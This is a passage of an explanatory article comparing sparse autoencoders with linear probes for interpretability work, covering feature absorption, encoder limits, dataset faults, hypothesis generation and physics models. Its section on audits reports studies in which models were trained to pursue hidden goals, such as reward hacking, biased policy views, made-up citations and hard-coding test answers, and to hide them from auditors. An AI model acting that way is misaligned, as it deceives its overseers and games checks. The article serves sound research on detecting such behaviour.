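To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and checked whether the old latents changed more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to recognise stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used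 to link to stylesheets.

A missing feature therefore has no detector of its own, and it also contaminates the latents for related features. This fits the finding that Gemma's SAEs lost information that helps recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks, though that experiment couldn't identify which features were missing.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making small groups of latents rebuild the activation on their own. But each small group acts like a narrow SAE, so hedging increases. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues made the two faults partly cancel by giving the smaller groups less weight in training. On Gemma 2 2B, moderately reducing that weight gave better sparse probes than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. No single weighting can balance every pair of features, so some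 of both faults remained.

### An encoder that takes only one step

Even an SAE with all the right directions can compute the wrong strengths. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions and have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). At most two are active at once, and strengths are never negative. Each activation then corresponds to exactly one set of concept strengths. The table shows the activation when each active concept has strength 1.

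| Active concepts | Activation (x₁, x₂) | Is concept 1 present? | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | No | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1) | Yes | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (−2, 0) | No | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | (0, −1) | Yes | −1 |

A latent for concept 1 should fire on (0, 1) and (0, −1) but not on (0, 0). Its encoder takes a weighted sum of the two entries and adds a constant. Because (0, 0) lies halfway between the other two points, the encoder's result there is the average of its results at those points. If the latent fires on both, it must also fire on (0, 0), whatever its weights are.

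Sparse coding can still find the right answer. Given the three directions, it searches for the few strengths that rebuild the activation, and only concepts 1 and 3 together produce (0, −1). It is slower than an SAE because it runs a new search for every activation, while an SAE learns one quick calculation and applies it to all of them.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that whenever there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, a standard SAE encoder can't always compute the best sparse code, even when sparse coding could recover it exactly. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that a more powerful encoder could in principle close the gap if training finds the right solution. In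 tests on small artificial datasets, O'Neill and colleagues got better codes from more complex encoders with little extra computing.

But a more powerful encoder can produce worse latents. One of the five designs in SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit SAE, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstructions but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions got better while its F1 got worse. They think the SAE was relying on accidental overlaps between directions instead of learning the features. This may help explain why simple encoders have been so hard to beat.

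### New combinations of familiar concepts

A linear probe also takes a single weighted sum, so it has the same limitation as the encoder. In the example with three concepts, a probe that thresholds x₁ + x₂ at 0.5 gets the first three rows right. If its training data never included concepts 1 and 3 together, the probe would look perfect, but its score on that combination is −1, so it misses concept 1.

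Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this at a larger scale, with 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts, usually ten active at once. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. In training, that concept appeared only alongside concepts from one half of the list, and in the test only alongside concepts from the other half. A classifier could therefore do well in training by using the accompanying concepts, but this would fail in the test.

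Sparse coding with the true directions gave the right answer about 97% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts, so the activations still contained the information needed for the new combinations.

In practice, the directions have to be learned from the data. Dictionary learning, the older technique that had slightly beaten probes on Gemma's activations, did this well with up to 500 concepts. Its accuracy on the new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for the linear probe. In a separate test with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, dictionary learning reached 88% and the probe reached 68%, while every kind of SAE did worse than the probe.

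To find out which part of the SAE caused the gap, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its directions and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This barely helped. More data didn't help the SAEs much either. With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised the correlation between dictionary learning's estimates of concept strengths and the true values from about 0.5 to 0.98. The best SAEs levelled off at about 0.45, even with 100,000 examples.

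The encoder therefore does limit performance, but in these tests the wrong directions did more damage. When the number of concepts grew to 5,000, neither dictionary learning nor the SAEs found directions close to the true ones, and dictionary learning fell behind the linear probe.

These results seem to conflict with SynthSAEBench, where linear probes were almost perfect even though the data had 21 times as many features as dimensions. One important difference is that SynthSAEBench draws its test and training activations from the same source, so the test doesn't use combinations deliberately withheld from training. Its activations also have hundreds of dimensions, compared with two in the example, which gives a probe much more room to avoid interference.

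Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that suggests real models may have too few dimensions for linear readouts to read every concept accurately. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, linear readouts need about 20,000 dimensions, while sparse coding needs about 920. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. However, a probe needs to read only one concept, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to it.

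It is still unclear whether new combinations of concepts make probes fail on real text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations, so their tests on real activations could not settle the question. The closest test on real text is the jailbreak study, where the ordinary probe performed very well on unfamiliar disguises. Some lie detectors did fail when truth and obedience no longer coincided, but their training examples had encouraged them to rely on obedience.

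### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) described another way that SAE training goes wrong. In the middle layers of many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. As a result, one direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations, 70–99.9% in the ten models studied.

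These massive activations can be mostly independent of the text's content, but an SAE greatly reduces its error by reconstructing them. Delisle and Tan allowed their SAEs 64 active latents per token. In three of the models, about 63 of those 64 helped reconstruct the dominant direction on tokens with massive activations. Overall variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction, hides how little this leaves for everything else. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

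Their fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error in the remaining directions by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. It also made the 50 latents with the largest effects on each model's predictions much more consistent across training runs.

Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 SAE latents to recognise the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories, and emotions. The fix changed the classifiers' average accuracy across the four tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. Individual results ranged from 2.44 points worse to 3.13 points better. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason SAE probes lose to ordinary ones, especially since many of the comparisons used Gemma 2 models, which were the least affected of the ten.

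The fix was more useful for choosing latents to intervene on. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the 50 with the largest effects. On Pythia 1.4B, this never worked with the standard SAE but worked 37.5% of the time after the fix. On Gemma 2 2B, it worked about 64% of the time with or without the fix.

### What better training could repair

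Absorption, hedging and wrong directions are failures by an SAE's own standard, because the feature exists in the data but the SAE represents it badly. Better training should be able to reduce them. Matryoshka SAEs already reduce them somewhat, although newer designs have brought little clear improvement on the 113 datasets. Sparse coding gets near-perfect results when given the true directions, so there is much room for improvement. But the methods that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried couldn't find those directions for 5,000 artificial concepts, and a real model may have millions.

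More latents would supply some of the missing features and reduce hedging, but could increase absorption. Training favours common and strong features because they lower the reconstruction error most. A rare kind of deception may matter a lot to a safety team but contribute almost nothing to the error, so it could be among the last features to get a latent. The team could add more examples of deception to the training data, as Bricken and colleagues did with biology, but it would have to know in advance what it wanted to find.

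Better training can't make an SAE's features match the user's concepts. Every test in SynthSAEBench concerns one of the true features, so a poorly chosen concept can't explain any of the gap. In real tasks, the model may have no single feature that matches, say, a benchmark's definition of harmful intent. Even a perfect SAE might then provide only component features, such as violence, secrecy and a request for instructions. The user would still need labelled examples to learn how to combine them, and could use those examples to train an ordinary probe instead.

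## Finding problems nobody has labelled

Researchers can't train a probe to detect a problem they haven't thought of, because training requires labelled examples of it. With an SAE, they can look through the latents that fire on a set of texts and find something unexpected. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this difference explains the mixed record of SAEs. They accept that simpler methods may be better for detecting or steering a concept the user can name, but consider SAEs especially powerful for discovering concepts the user can't name in advance.

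A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in this sense. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

### Faults in training data

Smith and colleagues found a fault like this while preparing their jailbreak study. In an early version of the data, they looked for the latents that best separated the harmful HarmBench prompts from the harmless Alpaca ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe trained on this data could have learned that questions are harmless.

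The team doubts it would have noticed this with probes alone, unless someone had read through the prompts. It also points out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor. Because the fault is in the text, developers could check their data with Gemma 2 and the free Gemma Scope SAEs before training a probe on a larger model that has no SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. The best single latent had an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Since the probes read only the last token, this difference could largely determine their predictions. The latent's text label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not reveal the problem, so the researchers had to look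 at where the latent fired.

An ordinary probe revealed the same fault. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression they had trained on this dataset over 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Most of these tokens were punctuation. Researchers interpret latents in much the same way, and the method works for any direction, including a probe's.

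Several other datasets had suspicious top latents. One latent picked out headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78, although it responded to strings of numbers. Another had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three tasks that classify news stories by topic. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the texts by length.

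### Wrong labels in CoLA

CoLA, a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, had a different problem, in that some of its labels appeared to be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76 on the dataset's labels. When it fired on a sentence labelled grammatical, the sentence often looked ungrammatical, as with "He will can go".

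To check the labels, they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. The vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of them. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with native speakers.

Kantamneni and colleagues then fitted three classifiers to the original labels: an ordinary probe, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and the grammar latent alone. They tested the classifiers on other sentences, using the majority vote as the right answer. The three were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by the SAE probe, and the ordinary probe was much less accurate than either.

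We would expect this if flexible classifiers learn the mistakes in their labels. The ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can learn any regular pattern in the mislabelling, while a classifier with one latent has only a weight and a threshold to adjust. But if the latent did better on the mislabelled sentences and no better overall, it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The latent is useful for finding suspect labels, but it isn't a better grammar detector.

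The 25% figure is probably too high, because some of the disagreements are mistakes by the language models used as judges. For example, they voted down "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but grammatical.

Here too, the ordinary probe could find the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues took the sentences labelled grammatical and listed those the probe was most confident were ungrammatical, which included "Susan hopes herself to sleep". One sentence, about tobacco, was in the top five for both the probe and the latent.

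In both the CoLA and the ChatGPT cases, the researchers found the fault through a latent first and tried the probe afterwards. The probe results therefore show that a team without an SAE could find these faults, but not that it would have thought to look for them. Kantamneni and colleagues also see two remaining advantages for SAEs. The first is that Neuronpedia already has descriptions and examples for many latents, which saves work. The second is that separate latents can reveal several independent faults in the same dataset, whereas a probe combines everything it has learned into a single direction. However, a team that is already training a probe can read the probe's most confident errors with almost no extra work.

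### Explaining an outcome

The best evidence for SAEs as a discovery tool comes from a task in which the labels are known and the explanation isn't. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a large collection of texts and an outcome for each one, such as news headlines and the number of clicks they received. They want to know what it is about the texts that predicts the outcome. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

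1. Train a TopK SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and keep the latents that remain.
3. Show a language model some texts that activate each remaining latent and ask it what they have in common. The answer becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks".

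The method selects a latent but ends up with a description, so it works only if the two match closely. Movva and colleagues prove how closely. Let Z be 1 when the latent fires on a text and 0 otherwise, and let Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description. The outcome Y lies between 0 and 1. The latent's predictive value is

S(Z) = | average of Y when Z = 1 − average of Y when Z = 0 |

and S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the description. Then

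S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts with Z = 0, share with Ẑ = 0)

Here precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description.

Suppose a latent fires on 10% of headlines. Readers click on 30% of those headlines and 10% of the rest, so S(Z) is 0.2. The description also fits 10% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the description must have a predictive value of at least 0.09. If precision and recall fall to 0.8, δ rises to 0.22, which is larger than S(Z), so predictive value is no longer guaranteed, although the description may still predict clicks.

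Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, on speeches in the US Congress (with the speaker's party as the outcome) and on restaurant reviews (with the rating as the outcome). Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three rival methods. On artificial datasets with known answers, its F1 was at least 0.06 higher. It was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. Some hypotheses are unsurprising, such as that Republicans talk about illegal immigration and that diners who mention food safety give low ratings, but Movva and colleagues also report findings about headlines and speeches that earlier detailed studies had missed.

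According to Peng and colleagues, the rival approaches included topic models, word frequencies, asking a language model to propose hypotheses from examples, and running the same pipeline on individual embedding entries without an SAE. The last tests the SAE most directly, but single entries are a weak baseline. Principal components would have been a stronger one, since they worked well for filtering deception probes. The language-model baseline may also have improved. Movva and colleagues attribute its weakness partly to how few examples a model could read at once, and newer models can read far more.

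Peng and colleagues give a good reason why flawed latents do less harm here than in detection. Once a latent has led to a hypothesis, researchers no longer need it, because they can label the texts for the concept directly and test whether it predicts the outcome. A latent that fires on only 60% of the headlines that express surprise can still lead to the right hypothesis, but a detector built on it would miss the other 40%.

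The testing step is essential because some of the thousands of latents will predict the outcome by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines SAE-based discovery with statistical tests for large numbers of hypotheses.

Researchers have used the same approach to study language models through the text they produce or learn from. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, which found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers would want to know this before training on the data, but might not think to test for it. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes the later SAE project that Smith and Nanda supervised. It treats latents as tags on each text and compares how often they occur in different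 collections. One finding was that Grok 4 stated its assumptions more often than other leading models did.

### Audits for hidden goals

For AI safety, the most important unknown is whether a model has a hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied how well people can find one. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training) and to hide this. Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the model, and three found it.

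A game with four teams is too small to show how much SAEs, or any other tool, contributed. The same people couldn't play again with different tools because they already knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids both problems by replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, but the success rate rose to 42% when many of them worked in parallel and pooled their findings.

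Anthropic tested an agent on a game in which it had to find a model's hidden goal, and found that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. The result might not carry over to other models, because Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, and the game has only one hidden goal.

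Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*, and SAEs did badly. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or making up citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. In each attempt, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

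The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The best tool, which doesn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second language model writes up to 100 varied pieces of raw text, and the model under investigation continues them. A similar tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%, and one that forces it to begin its answer with chosen words reached 51.6%. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model.

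SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools worked better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

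The SAE tool was at a disadvantage because it always showed latents from the same 50 general prompts. The agent couldn't use it to follow up a suspicion, whereas the agent could give the best tools a hint about what to try. But one of the tools that beat SAEs in the regulation case, an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations in words), also used only those 50 prompts.

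Even relevant latents didn't always lead the agent to the behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. A stronger agent might have used this clue better. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

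An auditor lacks the labels or outcomes that helped researchers rank latents in the more successful uses of SAEs. To find faults in datasets, researchers ranked latents by how well they separated two labelled classes, and HypotheSAEs ranks them by how well they predict an outcome. The tool in *AuditBench* took the 50 strongest latents on each token and used a language model to remove uninformative ones and incoherent groups, but neither step favours latents connected to the hidden behaviour. Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can narrow the search. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others in which an agent used this comparison to infer the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than with prompting. The comparison requires access to the earlier version of the model but not an SAE.

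### Physical concepts in a neutrino model

Physics is a better setting than language for checking whether a latent represents what it seems to, because simulations come with the right answers. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that works out which direction a neutrino came from. The model was trained on data from IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice that records faint light produced by neutrinos. It summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and the researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these vectors.

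A latent counted as representing a physical concept only if it identified that concept on new events, and still did so after the events were matched on brightness, number of light pulses and other properties that could explain the link. Most latents matched none of the concepts tested, and only a few passed. The clearest one fired on bright events in which the detector had fully recorded most of the pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after.

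A linear probe predicted the size of the model's error in direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for it. The SAE probably didn't lose this information, because its reconstructions accounted for 99.4% of the variance and changed the model's direction estimates by only 0.65 degrees on average. The information was probably spread over many latents, while the probe could combine all 256 numbers. Probes could also partly predict the shape of an event, which no individual latent captured.

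The search for unexpected concepts also produced little. Some latents varied smoothly with the neutrino's direction, a concept the researchers had not specified in advance, but none of these latents passed the matching test. Only concepts that the researchers had already defined and could measure passed. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues still think SAEs have an advantage in this search, because latents can reveal candidate concepts before anyone has named them, which a probe can't do.

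The SAE did help the researchers find a way to identify reliable direction estimates. Removing the latent for bright, well-recorded events increased the direction error by only 0.034 degrees, hardly more than the 0.024 degrees from removing unrelated latents. The activations therefore contained information about event quality that the direction estimate barely used, so the researchers trained a second output to predict the size of the error. When they kept the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. The second output is a supervised method, trained on labelled errors, and it reads the full activation. The probe's score of 0.925 could also have suggested training it.

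### How well the division of labour holds up

The claim that SAEs are weaker on known concepts is based on direct comparisons across many tasks. There are exceptions, such as Goodfire's detector of personal information, and Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs always do worse on known concepts.

The claim that SAEs are better at finding unknown concepts has much less support. HypotheSAEs is the strongest example and clearly beat several rivals, but Movva and Peng led both that study and the paper that makes the general argument. In Peng and colleagues' other main example, Lindsey and others used a method closely related to SAEs to examine how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ends in that word, which suggested that the model planned the rhyme in advance, and further experiments confirmed it. The discovery is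 impressive, but it doesn't show whether another method would have found the same thing. *AuditBench* did compare SAEs with other methods on unknown targets, and the SAEs did poorly.

These results better fit the narrower claim that SAEs are useful when researchers have a labelled outcome but don't know what explains it, because researchers can use the labels to pick out a few latents worth reading. When there is no such outcome, as in an audit, the evidence that SAEs find more than other tools is weak.

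Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument matters less to anyone who thinks the most important problems involve concepts people can already name, such as requests for help with weapons. A safety team can still benefit from both methods by using latents to look for faults in its training data and then training an ordinary probe on the corrected data, as Smith and colleagues did.

Researchers could test whether the SAE is worth having for that first step. They could plant known faults in many datasets, as Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models, and give each dataset to several agents that haven't been told what is wrong. One agent would get SAE latents, another would get an ordinary probe's highest-scoring tokens and most confident errors, and a third would get only the texts and labels. Comparing their results would show whether latents reveal faults that the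 other methods miss, rather than only whether a probe can confirm a fault that someone has already found.
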